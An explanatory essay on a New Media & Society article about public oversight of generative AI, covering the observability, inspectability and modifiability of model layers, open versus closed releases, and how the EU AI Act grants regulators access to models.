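# "Observe, inspect, modify": Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch on governing generative AI

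## The article and its conceptual argument

*Observe, inspect, modify* is an article in New Media & Society about how governments can oversee AI systems such as ChatGPT. Fabian Ferrari, José van Dijck and Antal van den Bosch of Utrecht University argue that democratic oversight depends on outsiders being able to observe, inspect and change such systems. The journal put the article online on 29 November 2023 and printed it in May 2025. The Dutch Research Council supported the authors through its Spinoza programme.

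Ferrari then reworked the argument alone in "The Governance of Generative AI", a chapter in the 2025 book *Governing the Digital Society*. Ferrari finished the chapter in December 2023, so it dates from the same period as the article. This account is based on the article's abstract, its registered reference list and the chapter.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and by November 2023 the company claimed that 92 percent of Fortune 500 companies used it. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in early 2023 over data privacy, and Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation on similar grounds. In late 2023 the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. The first draft, from April 2021, had no explicit provisions for generative AI, and Germany and France were now suggesting that the law leave out the companies that make the underlying models. In the abstract, Ferrari, van Dijck and van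 den Bosch describe the problem as a lack of agreed benchmarks for judging whether an oversight mechanism works.

The argument uses two terms throughout. A generative AI system is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in training data. Ferrari's example in the chapter is a system that takes in Hemingway's novels and produces Hemingway-inspired travel stories. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, on which developers build many applications. ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney are both built on foundation models, as *Foundation models are platform models* (2024) explains. Italy's ban on ChatGPT was therefore directed at an application rather than the model underneath it, which raises the question of which of the two a law should address.

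### Regulatory objects

Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch take their answer from science and technology studies, which examines how technical work and society shape each other. They want readers to see generative AI systems as "regulatory objects", material things open to negotiation, and not as mysterious forces that threaten humanity. A regulatory object is what regulators understand themselves to be regulating, a definition that Ferrari's chapter credits to Elizabeth Fisher's 2014 article on chemicals. Fisher noticed that people readily accept that society helps decide whether a chemical is safe, but much less readily that it helps decide what counts as the chemical.

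Genetically modified crops show how much work that second decision can take. In *Creating a new object of government*, Lezaun followed the EU's effort, from the late 1990s on, to trace every genetically modified organism that moves through its territory. New rules required companies to record modified material in food and feed and to pass the record on with each sale. Officials had to choose a unit to record, and they settled on the "transformation event", the particular act of genetic modification from which an organism descends. An unambiguous official name let them enter the event in a database, which Lezaun calls "bureaucratic nominalism". They could check the records only because standard laboratory methods let them find the matching DNA fragments in actual shipments.

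Ferrari et al. ask for the same two things in generative AI: a definition that regulators share and a standard way to detect where the systems are in use. Oversight suffers if two authorities understand the object differently, whether inside one country or across the Atlantic. The parallel is useful but rather loose. A transformation event leaves recognisable DNA in the organisms that descend from it. If a company fine-tunes a foundation model (trains it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use) and sells the result under a new name, the product carries no agreed marker of the same kind, and it isn't obvious whether a regulator should treat it as the old object or a new one.

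Stock markets are the closest precedent, because there too the thing being regulated is software. Seyfert, in *Codes, Strategien, Verhalten*, a revised German version of an article that Ferrari cites, studied Germany's 2013 High-Frequency Trading Act, which covers programs that place and withdraw orders within fractions of a second. Politicians had worried about manipulative algorithms, and Seyfert points out that no one can call an algorithm manipulative until someone has decided where one algorithm stops and the next begins. A trading program is usually a chain of smaller programs, and what one firm counts as a single algorithm another firm counts as several. Ferrari concludes that regulators must distinguish the algorithm from the trading platform and the trading firm, however closely the three work together. In generative AI, the similar confusion is between ChatGPT, the model it runs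 on and OpenAI.

Drawing such a line also changes the things it separates. In the abstract of the English version, Seyfert describes regulation as "co-producing" algorithms, because the rules help determine what an algorithm is and what it ought to do. This matters for the article's third condition, the power to modify.

### From transparency to observability

The article does not simply ask for "AI transparency", a term Ferrari rejects in the chapter as underspecified and vague. A company counts as transparent whether it publishes a one-page summary of its training data or hands over the full dataset, because the term doesn't specify what a company must show, in what form, or to whom. This vagueness also lets companies pretend to be transparent. Ferrari notes that researchers and US senators criticised documentation from OpenAI and Meta for giving far too little detail.

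The replacement, observability, comes from Rieder and Hofmann's *Towards platform observability* (2020), which is about online platforms such as YouTube, Uber and Airbnb. They argue that the usual case for transparency assumes that disclosure makes a thing visible, that seeing it brings insight, and that insight leads to sound regulatory judgement. Any of these steps can fail, since whoever discloses chooses what to leave out, and organisations change their behaviour when they know they are being watched, sometimes through "window dressing".

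An inspector may not learn much even from honest disclosure. In a spam filter, users label their mail and the program learns to associate every word with spam or not-spam, but nobody can trace a given decision to one factor. YouTube has no single algorithm to disclose because its recommendations come from two separate models, one that picks out hundreds of candidate videos and another that ranks them. Users' behaviour keeps feeding back into both.

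Where transparency names a state, observability concerns "the conditions for the practice of observing". Rieder and Hofmann give it three principles:

- **Widen the view.** Researchers and regulators should study what a platform does to society at large and judge it against the public interest. Whether an algorithm is biased is only one of the questions.
- **Keep watching.** Platforms change all the time, so an audit soon goes stale. Germany's Federal Cartel Office already does something like this for petrol: stations must report their prices in real time, and apps pass them on to drivers.
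- **Build the capacity to understand.** Data are of use only to people with the skills and money to interpret them. Rieder and Hofmann want lasting centres of expertise, perhaps a European Platform Observatory, and a role for journalists and civil society as well as for regulators.

Ferrari keeps the shift from a state to a practice and specifies what the wider view includes. In the chapter, observing generative AI means seeing how consumer applications, foundation models and computing infrastructure are connected, since a change to the model affects the layers above and below it. The article calls this "industrial" observability and the chapter calls it "analytical" observability. The older term, "industrial", seems better because the thing being observed is an industry. The third principle gets less attention. Ferrari wants parliamentary committees, regulators and scientific institutions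 with expert staff to take part in oversight, but says little about how they would acquire that expertise or who would pay for it.

### The case against closed models

Ferrari argues that companies already oversee their own generative AI systems, and that this is the problem. With no AI Act yet in force, the firms that made the systems also set the safety standards for them. They owned both the means of production and, in Ferrari's phrase, "the means of generative AI oversight". They also lobbied over the rules meant to bind them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU market if it could not comply with the AI Act. Ferrari compares this with Uber, which organised customer petitions aimed at regulators, and expects similar efforts from OpenAI.

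In the other half of the critique, Ferrari holds that firms have no economic reason to open their foundation models, because competitors would benefit. The history of the technology partly supports this. In 2017, Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current foundation models, and OpenAI then built its own models on it. OpenAI has not disclosed all the sources of its training data.

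Still, "no economic reason" is too strong. Google published the transformer, and Meta released its LLaMA models in a comparatively open form, so companies evidently sometimes see an advantage in disclosure. It is enough for the argument that companies decide what outsiders see and can change that decision later. Rieder and Hofmann found this with platforms, which can start and stop voluntary data access for researchers at will and control its scope.

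The three authors had already pressed for disclosure earlier in 2023, in a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* titled *Foundation models and the privatization of public knowledge* (Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch, 2023). They were concerned with what happens to knowledge when private companies own the models that help to produce it. They wanted foundation models to become both open and public, and insisted that the two are different. According to a 2023 summary of the comment by AlgoSoc, a research programme in which van Dijck is a principal investigator, "open" means available for detailed inspection and replication, while "public" means treated as a utility that everyone can use.

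Availability and openness don't always go together. A free chatbot from a secretive company may be widely available, but nobody outside the company can examine it. A model with published weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its outputs) is fairly open, but it is of little use to someone without the hardware to run it.

In the later work, "public" now describes inspectability, which is about who may examine a model. The idea of a utility is not among the three conditions in either the abstract or the chapter. This is a real loss of ambition, because a government could meet all three conditions and leave the same few companies in charge of the models. Ferrari seems aware of this, and warns at the end of the chapter that rules against problems like fake news are superficial if they ignore who holds the power.

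### Three conditions and their interdependence

The conditions themselves are short to state:

- **Observability:** outsiders can see how applications, models and computing infrastructure fit together.
- **Public inspectability:** specified people can examine specified parts of a model in detail, from its training data to its code.
- **Technical modifiability:** public rules can bring about changes in a system's technical properties.

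The abstract only lists the three conditions. In the chapter, Ferrari calls them interdependent, so that regulators can act on them only when all three are present. Roughly, the reasoning is that a regulator who cannot tell a model from a chatbot does not know what to ask for. One who can tell them apart but has no access to the model's properties can only observe from outside, and Ferrari calls observation alone "futile". An inspector who finds a fault but cannot have it corrected has achieved little. The power to order changes is not enough either, because a government that defines what it regulates as broadly as possible can use that power for censorship. Ferrari's example is China's rules on labelling AI-generated content.

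Rieder and Hofmann's own examples suggest that inspection can achieve a good deal without any power to modify. The programmer David Kriesel collected data from the German railway's timetable service and used them to challenge the official figures on delays. The City of Amsterdam has gathered data from Airbnb's website since 2017 to check whether landlords obey the rules on short-term rentals. Neither could modify the software, but Kriesel had an audience and the city had rules that it could hold landlords to.

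Courts could work the same way for generative AI. A novelist who learns that a company trained its model on her books cannot alter the model, but she can take that evidence to a judge, who may be able to order a remedy. Inspection on its own is therefore useful as long as somebody else can act on the findings. Ferrari's claim can stand for a system of oversight as a whole, but it is too strong for any single institution within it. A university or newspaper doesn't need the power to modify anything, but it does need protection. When researchers at New York University built a tool to study political advertising on Facebook, the company sent them a cease-and-desist letter.

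The trading case challenges the claim more, because regulators there changed the software without reading it. In 2012 Peer Steinbrück, the Social Democrats' candidate for chancellor, proposed that the state approve each trading algorithm after examining its strategy. The 2013 Act dropped that idea because firms would not reveal their code, there was far too much of it to check, and the authorities lacked the staff. Firms instead had to tag every order an algorithm generated and keep their trading data for five years, so that supervisors could reconstruct events afterwards. According to Seyfert, the tagging rule forced firms to redraw the boundaries between algorithms in their systems and to separate human from automated trading.

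Coombs's *What is an algorithm?* reconstructs the rule's history from fifteen interviews with people involved in putting it into practice. According to The Regulatory Review's *Evaluating Germany's Success in Regulating High-Frequency Trading* (2016), Coombs accepts that the tags did not mirror the algorithms, but thinks critics who dwell on this miss the point, because regulators will never have the resources for perfect oversight and the rule still made trading more transparent and improved the industry's culture.

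Seyfert adds a democratic argument that is in tension with Ferrari's. If regulators must understand the code before they may act, authority passes to a small group of technical experts, and the rest of the public is excluded from the discussion. Rules about results avoid this problem. Ferrari cites Seyfert on the need to define the object but does not discuss this argument.

The German authorities still needed observation, because they depended on their tags and stored data, but they did not routinely inspect the code. AI regulators probably could not do the same. An exchange's order book lists the orders to buy and sell each security in a fixed format, and supervisors can work backwards from it. There is no comparable public record of what chatbots tell their users, so a regulator of generative AI will probably have to look inside the model more often than a market supervisor has to read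 code.

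## The three conditions applied to the parts of a model

A regulator who wants to look inside a model first needs to know what it consists of. Ferrari's chapter places the model in a larger stack of technology and divides the model itself into five layers. The layers differ in their file format, how an outsider could examine them and who could change them.

### Applications, models and infrastructure

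"Observe, inspect, modify" uses the image of a tree from van Dijck's earlier work on online platforms. Chatbots and other consumer applications are at the top, foundation models form the trunk, and computing infrastructure lies underneath. The infrastructure includes the graphics processors that do the calculations and the companies that supply them, from chipmakers such as Nvidia to data centre operators such as Equinix. Because the levels are connected, if a developer replaces a model with one twice the size, the answers of every chatbot built on it may change, and each answer will probably take more computing power.

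Ferrari considers all three levels equally important, but the chapter then concentrates on the trunk, which leaves a gap. When Ferrari asks how regulators could reduce misinformation from ChatGPT, the suggestions are stronger safety filters, watermarks and better content moderation. A filter that blocks a reply before the user sees it is usually part of the application, so none of the five layers covers it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, lists similar controls, such as a cap on how many outputs a user can request and pre-written answers to dangerous questions. An inspector with full access to the model would still not know exactly what ChatGPT's users see.

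### The five layers

Ferrari credits the five inspectable layers to *Observe, inspect, modify*. The chapter also has a table of who could modify each layer and why. Put together, the two look like this:

| Layer | Format | How to inspect it | Who could modify it | Reason to modify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text, images, video | Model card, dataset | Developers, before training | Less bias and harmful content; data protection |
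| Fine-tuning data | Text, dialogue, labels | Model card, dataset | Deployers, during fine-tuning | Control over later adjustments to the model; data protection |
| Network architecture | Configuration file | Model card, configuration file | Developers before training; users of trainable models | Smaller size, shorter training, lower energy use |
| Trained weights | Weights file | Model card, weights file | Developers; users who train from scratch | "No reason to modify" |
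| Scripts | Computer code | Model card, code | Developers; users who train from scratch | Replication, retraining, control of output |

A model card is a document in which the developer describes a model's data, intended uses and known biases. Deployers are companies that adapt a model and offer it for a particular use.

Ferrari has in mind a public rule that prompts a change, which the developer or deployer then carries out, though the word "modify" can easily suggest an official rewriting a model's code. Regulators don't appear in the "who" column. The text mentions them once, where Ferrari wants both users and regulators to be able to change fine-tuning data.

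A model learns from its training data. Before training, a developer can leave out a dataset or alter it, for example by masking gendered pronouns and first names so that the model picks up fewer stereotypes. After training, it is largely too late to do this. When OpenAI built GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, it tried to remove test questions from the training data so that the model could not memorise the answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that a bug left some of them in, and that OpenAI kept the model because retraining was too expensive. A regulator's order to retrain such a model would therefore be a drastic measure.

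Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pre-training datasets and easier to replace. Google named the databases it used for Med-PaLM, a medical version of its PaLM model. They included more than 200,000 questions and answers. A hospital that fine-tunes a chatbot on patient records could delete one patient's file and run the fine-tuning again.

The architecture is the network's design, and a configuration file records details such as the number and width of its layers. A leaner design can save energy, but the developer has to choose it before training because the weights only fit the design they were trained for.

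The weights file is the hardest part to inspect by reading. It contains billions of unlabeled numbers, so in practice an inspector has to run the model and test its answers. The scripts are the code that trains the model and generates its output. Without them, outsiders can't repeat the training.

### How much text is 45 terabytes?

Ferrari's only figure for the size of a training set is wrong. According to the chapter, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on 45 terabytes of text, or about 300 billion words. Both numbers match figures in the GPT-3 paper, but those figures measure different things.

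The 45 terabytes were compressed raw text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI filtered this down to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 percent, which came to roughly 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The 300 billion tokens that OpenAI ran through the model in training came from the filtered Common Crawl and four smaller collections: other web pages, two sets of books and English Wikipedia. These sources do not include GitHub, which the chapter gives as a source for GPT-3.5.

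BLOOM, the open model that Ferrari contrasts with OpenAI's, was trained on 1.61 terabytes of text, or about 341 billion tokens, according to *BLOOM* (2022). At that rate, 45 terabytes would hold around 9.5 trillion tokens, more than thirty times the chapter's figure.

The slip doesn't hurt Ferrari's argument and, if anything, helps it by showing how little people can learn about training data from a headline number. Filtering involves choices that outsiders may want to check. *BLOOM* cites a block list that was meant to remove pornography from another collection but also removed text by LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. An inspector who had the filtered datasets but not the sampling rates would still misjudge the influence of each source. Common Crawl made up 82 percent of the tokens in GPT-3's five collections but only 60 percent of the training mix, while OpenAI went through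 Wikipedia 3.4 times during training.

Training sets have since grown about a hundredfold. DeepSeek trained its open-weight model V4-Pro on 32 trillion tokens, according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026). Nobody can read that much, but people can search it with the right tool. In *The ROOTS Search Tool*, Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) built a search engine for all of BLOOM's training text that finds exact phrases and near matches. With a similar tool, a novelist could search a commercial model's training text for passages from her own books.

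### Solaiman's gradient

Who should be able to examine all this? Ferrari rejects the choice between fully open and fully closed models and turns to Solaiman, who distinguishes six levels of release:

- **Fully closed:** only the developer has access, as with Google's image generator Imagen when Google announced it.
- **Gradual or staged:** the developer releases the system in steps. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.
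- **Hosted:** people use the model through a website or app, as with Midjourney and ChatGPT.
- **Cloud-based or API:** programmers send requests from their own software and can sometimes fine-tune the model. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 this way.
- **Downloadable:** people can run the model on their own machines, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
- **Fully open:** every part is available. BLOOM is one of Solaiman's examples.

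A more open release makes a system easier for outsiders to audit but makes misuse harder for the developer to prevent. A company that hosts its model can monitor users and cut them off. It has no such control over downloaded copies, and anyone with a copy can switch off the safety filters. A staged release can also go wrong. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after twelve days.

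"Observe, inspect, modify" accepts this trade-off, conceding that an open model without adequate safeguards may be no better than a closed model with robust ones. Stanford researchers, for example, took their open model Alpaca offline over safety concerns. The concession seems right, but someone has to verify that the closed model's safeguards are robust, and the company has an interest in the answer. This makes outside inspection of closed models more important.

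A single scale from closed to open doesn't describe that kind of inspection well, because a regulator may need to see every layer of a model that stays closed to everyone else. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on how much to disclose. That would have given a few people deeper access, but OpenAI would have chosen them, and public inspectability requires public rules for deciding who gets access.

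### Five layers in practice

BLOOM is the chapter's example of openness. Hundreds of researchers in a collaboration called BigScience built it with public French computing time and shared it on Hugging Face, a website for AI models. They published the architecture, the fine-tuning data and the code. Anyone can download the weights under a licence that forbids thirteen kinds of use.

The training data are the exception. BigScience could offer only 223 of the 498 datasets for direct download, because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original owners. Researchers could apply to work with the rest. BigScience had asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission, and their terms limited what it could share. Ferrari wants European rules to serve both openness and privacy, but the two conflict here.

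OpenAI's GPT models are the chapter's closed counterpart, and they became more closed over time. For GPT-3, the company published the architecture and a table of data sources but kept the weights private. Three years later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, with OpenAI citing competition and safety as the reasons.

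More recent models fall into three groups, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates by what the developer releases. Closed-weight models are available only through an API, open-weight models come with their weights, and open-source models come with training data and code as well. One model from each group shows how far apart they now are:

| Layer | GPT-6 Astra (closed, 2026) | gpt-oss-120b (open-weight, 2025) | Apertus 1.5 (fully open, 2026) |
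|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Size bracket and broad categories | A few sentences | All datasets downloadable |
| Fine-tuning data | Not listed separately | A sentence on subject areas | Downloadable |
| Architecture | Not described | Described in detail | Described in detail |
| Weights | Withheld | Downloadable | Downloadable after accepting a use policy |
| Scripts | Training code withheld | Code to run the model, not to train it | Training and evaluation code |

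GPT-6 Astra is an OpenAI model from September 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the company wrote for the EU AI Act, puts the amount of text at "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest bracket on the form. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, and it describes the types of websites that OpenAI crawled, such as "legal and government resources". The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds little beyond the phrase "diverse datasets". These documents show that OpenAI used web pages, but a novelist could not tell from them whether her books were in the training data.

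The open-weight model also comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the architecture in detail, including the 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters (another word for weights). It says only that the data consisted of trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and that OpenAI filtered out hazardous material. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) argues that nobody can meaningfully study a model without knowing its training data and procedures. It uses the term "open-washing" for companies that benefit from a reputation for openness without being substantively open. The charge doesn't quite fit gpt-oss, which OpenAI calls open-weight rather than open-source, but a regulator who accepted open weights as proof that a model can be inspected would be missing two of the five layers and part of a third.

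Apertus is a project of two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss supercomputing centre. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that they trained only on openly available data and applied website owners' opt-outs retroactively, which avoids much of BLOOM's difficulty. They also published the model at successive stages of training, so outsiders can check what each stage changed. Apertus would miss Solaiman's top level, which rules out gated access, because users have to accept a policy before they download the weights. BLOOM reaches that level even though fewer than half of its datasets can be downloaded. The five layers describe the difference between these models better than the gradient does.

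Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still perform worse than open-weight ones, but the gap may be closing. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six models released with their data, code and training logs. The largest ranks first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks when compared with four open-weight models from around the same time.

### Changing the weights

The entry "no reason to modify" for trained weights is the weakest in the chapter's table. Ferrari is referring to manual editing, explaining that weights are the end result of training and that someone who alters them by hand will probably make the model worse. This is true of careless editing, but developers have other ways to change weights, and some of them serve Ferrari's goals for regulation.

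Fine-tuning is the most common modification. The fine-tuning data affect a model only because further training on them adjusts its weights. So according to the table, there is a reason to change the second layer but not the fourth, even though the change takes effect in the fourth. Solaiman lists fine-tuning among the tools for reducing risk and mentions a version of GPT-3 that developers fine-tuned on examples chosen to reflect particular values.

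Developers can also extend a finished model considerably. *BLOOM+1* (2022) describes work to add German, Russian, Korean and other languages to BLOOM models that lacked them. The Apertus team continued training its 2025 models on trillions of additional tokens, which taught them to process images and sound. It enlarged the vocabulary but otherwise kept the architecture. The chapter's table lists a reason to change the architecture but none to change the weights.

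Two more methods are closer to what a regulator might order. Unlearning adjusts a model's weights to remove a particular ability or the influence of particular data. Model editing makes a small, calculated change to selected weights to correct a single fact, such as the name of a head of government. Neither is fully reliable, since unlearned material can resurface and an edit can disrupt other answers.

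Still, they address a problem that the chapter leaves open. Ferrari gives data protection as a reason to modify training data, but also explains that it is too late to do so once a model exists. If a finished model reproduces someone's private details, the possible remedies are to filter its output, retrain it fully or change its weights. OpenAI couldn't afford to retrain GPT-3, and a filter leaves the details inside the model. The table would be more accurate if the entry read "no reason to edit by hand".

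Open weights complicate the third condition in another way, because they let anyone modify a model, including people who want to remove its safeguards. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI also notes that after release it cannot add protections to downloaded copies or revoke access to them.

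If a regulator orders a change to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI can replace the model on its own servers, and every user gets the new version. If the order concerns gpt-oss, OpenAI can publish a corrected version but cannot make people who have already downloaded the old one switch. This difference complicates Ferrari's view that the three conditions belong together.

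## The conditions tested against the EU AI Act and company disclosure

Ferrari tested the three conditions against the AI Act, but finished the chapter before the EU had a final text. The enacted law addresses several of Ferrari's complaints. It gives the European Commission deep access to models, though the public still sees very little of them.

### The drafts that Ferrari read

The Commission's original proposal sorted AI systems by risk, and the European Parliament's 2023 position added rules for generative AI. Developers would have to disclose that content was AI-generated, publish summaries of the copyrighted data they had trained on, and design their foundation models with adequate safeguards against illegal content. Ferrari objected to the German and French suggestion to exempt these developers, because the burden of compliance would then fall on smaller European companies that used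 the models, while the models' owners could avoid accountability.

A near-final text of the Act from January 2024 still covered developers, under rules for "general-purpose AI models". But Ferrari objected that it did not say which components of a model regulators could inspect or how anyone would enforce a change to a model.

Parliament wanted safeguards against illegal content, but the final Act does not make them a general duty. Article 53, which sets the basic obligations of all general-purpose model developers, covers documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Ferrari also describes lower energy consumption as one of the Act's requirements, but the final text only requires developers of these models to document the models' energy use.

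### What applies in December 2026

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those that police and migration authorities use. It did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe points out. The main dates are now:

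- **2 August 2025:** The duties of general-purpose model developers began, with special rules for models already on the market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).
- **2 August 2026:** Most of the remaining rules began to apply, including the Commission's powers over these models and the duty to mark AI-generated content.
- **2 December 2026:** The grace period for marking ended for systems that were on the market before August.
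- **2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028:** The rules for the two groups of high-risk systems take effect.

The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so for now the evidence is mostly the wording of the law.

### Observing the object

The Act treats models and applications separately, as Ferrari wanted. The European Commission counts a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm across the EU, and its developer has extra duties. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, so it would count as general-purpose but fall well below the systemic-risk threshold.

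These thresholds are crude, and the Commission is reviewing the higher one, but they give officials something to count, much as the "transformation event" did for modified crops. The EU has also partly settled the duties of a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model and sells the result. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a model developer's duties only in exceptional cases.

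The Act does less to show how applications, models and infrastructure fit together. Annex XI lists what developers must document for regulators, including the types of application a model can go into and the computing power and energy used to train it. Developers don't have to identify the applications that actually use the model, or the chipmakers and data centre operators they depend on.

The Omnibus closes part of this gap by changing who supervises what. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office is now the sole supervisor of applications built by the developer of the underlying model. One authority can therefore trace the effects of a change in OpenAI's model on ChatGPT. If an Italian start-up builds a chatbot on the same model, a national authority will normally supervise the chatbot while the Commission supervises the model. Since July 2026, such a start-up has been able to complain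 to the Commission about OpenAI through a channel for downstream providers, the Act's term for companies that build on a model.

### Who can inspect which layer

The final Act says much more clearly than the drafts which parts of a model are open to whom. Applied to Ferrari's five layers, the rules look like this:

| Layer | The public | Companies that build on the model | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
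| Training data | Summary | Type, origin and curation | Also amount, selection and bias checks |
| Fine-tuning data | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Description of fine-tuning, for models with systemic risk |
| Architecture | Nothing required | Architecture and number of parameters | Also design choices and the reasons for them |
| Trained weights | Nothing required | Nothing required | Access during an evaluation |
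| Scripts | Nothing required | Nothing required | Source code during an evaluation |

The middle column, which comes from Annex XII, seems to give other companies a lot of information, given that OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-6 Astra. However, Article 53 lets developers protect trade secrets when they inform these companies, who could therefore receive rather little of that information in practice.

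Regulators can get the documents on request. To examine the model itself, they need Article 92, which lets the Commission run an evaluation if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The article lists APIs and source code as means of access. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logging of what the evaluators do.

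The Commission can appoint outside experts for this work, but it must check their independence, including any contracts with model developers over at least the previous twelve months. OpenAI planned to choose such outsiders itself for GPT-4. Public rules now govern that choice, which improves public inspectability.

The regulation also allows evaluators to "inspect and modify the system state" during a session. Despite the similar wording, this has little to do with Ferrari's third condition, because the evaluators make changes to see how the model reacts, while everyone else keeps using the same version.

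The regulation's list doesn't mention training data. The list is open-ended, and "internal access" may well cover datasets, but access to the most publicly disputed layer shouldn't depend on interpretation. Annex XI only requires developers to describe their data, and descriptions can mislead, as the confusion over GPT-3's 45 terabytes shows.

These provisions give researchers no general right of access. Researchers can serve as the Commission's experts or sit on its scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to systemic risks, but the experts must keep what they learn confidential. A university team that wants to publish its findings about GPT-6 Astra has to rely on whatever access OpenAI offers. Ferrari's idea of democratic oversight included parliamentary committees and scientific institutions, whereas the Act leaves the inspection of models almost entirely to the Commission.

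Everyone else can read the summary of training data, which follows a European Commission template from July 2025. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers must publish a list of the websites that supplied the most data. A newspaper can look for its own site in that list, but copies of a novelist's books may have come from someone else's site.

Article 53 exempts a model from the documentation duties if its developer releases it under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and every developer must still provide the public summary. A company can qualify without publishing its datasets or training code, so the law rewards the partial openness that critics call "open-washing". BLOOM, however, might not qualify, because its licence restricts how people use it.

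Companies can also point to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 to show that they comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. Joining is voluntary, but a company that doesn't join has to demonstrate compliance another way. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", because following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

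The United States took a different approach in June 2026, when an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were withholding the details. Americans therefore can't read the rules for testing, whereas the EU publishes the rules its inspectors work under, even though it keeps much of what they find confidential.

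### Ordering a change

The Act also addresses Ferrari's complaint about enforcement, at least on paper. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer meet its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses.

The procedure partly supports Ferrari's claim that the conditions depend on one another. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so inspection normally has to come before modification. In an emergency, however, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the rules.

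Article 93 doesn't specify which layer a developer must change. Suppose an evaluation finds that a model gives dangerous help with hacking. The company could retrain the model on different data, fine-tune it to refuse, or put a filter in front of it. All three might count as mitigation, but the filter leaves the model unchanged. For models without systemic risk, the Commission can enforce the basic duties or take the model off the market, but it has few options in between.

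The Act places its more specific technical demands on applications. In the Council of the EU's text, Article 50 requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video so that software can detect them. It also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

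Marking is the Act's closest equivalent to the DNA test for modified crops, but it is less informative. Article 50 requires a mark that identifies content as artificial, but the mark need not name the model that made the content. Ferrari worried that OpenAI or Google would dominate the choice of watermarking techniques. The Act should limit that danger by requiring interoperable marks and providing for a code of practice on them, but companies still choose their own methods.

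The clearest case of modifiability came with the Omnibus. It bans applications built to generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans applications that foreseeably produce such content and lack reasonable safeguards. The preamble's examples of safeguards include data cleaning, training the model to refuse, and filters on prompts and outputs. These apply to the training data, the fine-tuning and the application, so a public rule presses companies to change particular technical properties. The ban also restores Parliament's lost demand for safeguards, but only for this kind of content.

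The preamble also covers open models. When people get around the safeguards, a company must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. A law probably can't require more of a developer that has no control over downloaded copies.

### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what developers tell the public. Academics from Stanford and other universities published the first edition in October 2023, a month before *Observe, inspect, modify* came out. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) agree with Ferrari that transparency is a "nebulous concept". They keep the word but define it through 100 indicators covering the resources behind a model, the model itself and its use. This weakens Ferrari's case against the term, because the people who measure transparency can define it as specifically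 as they choose.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own search for six |

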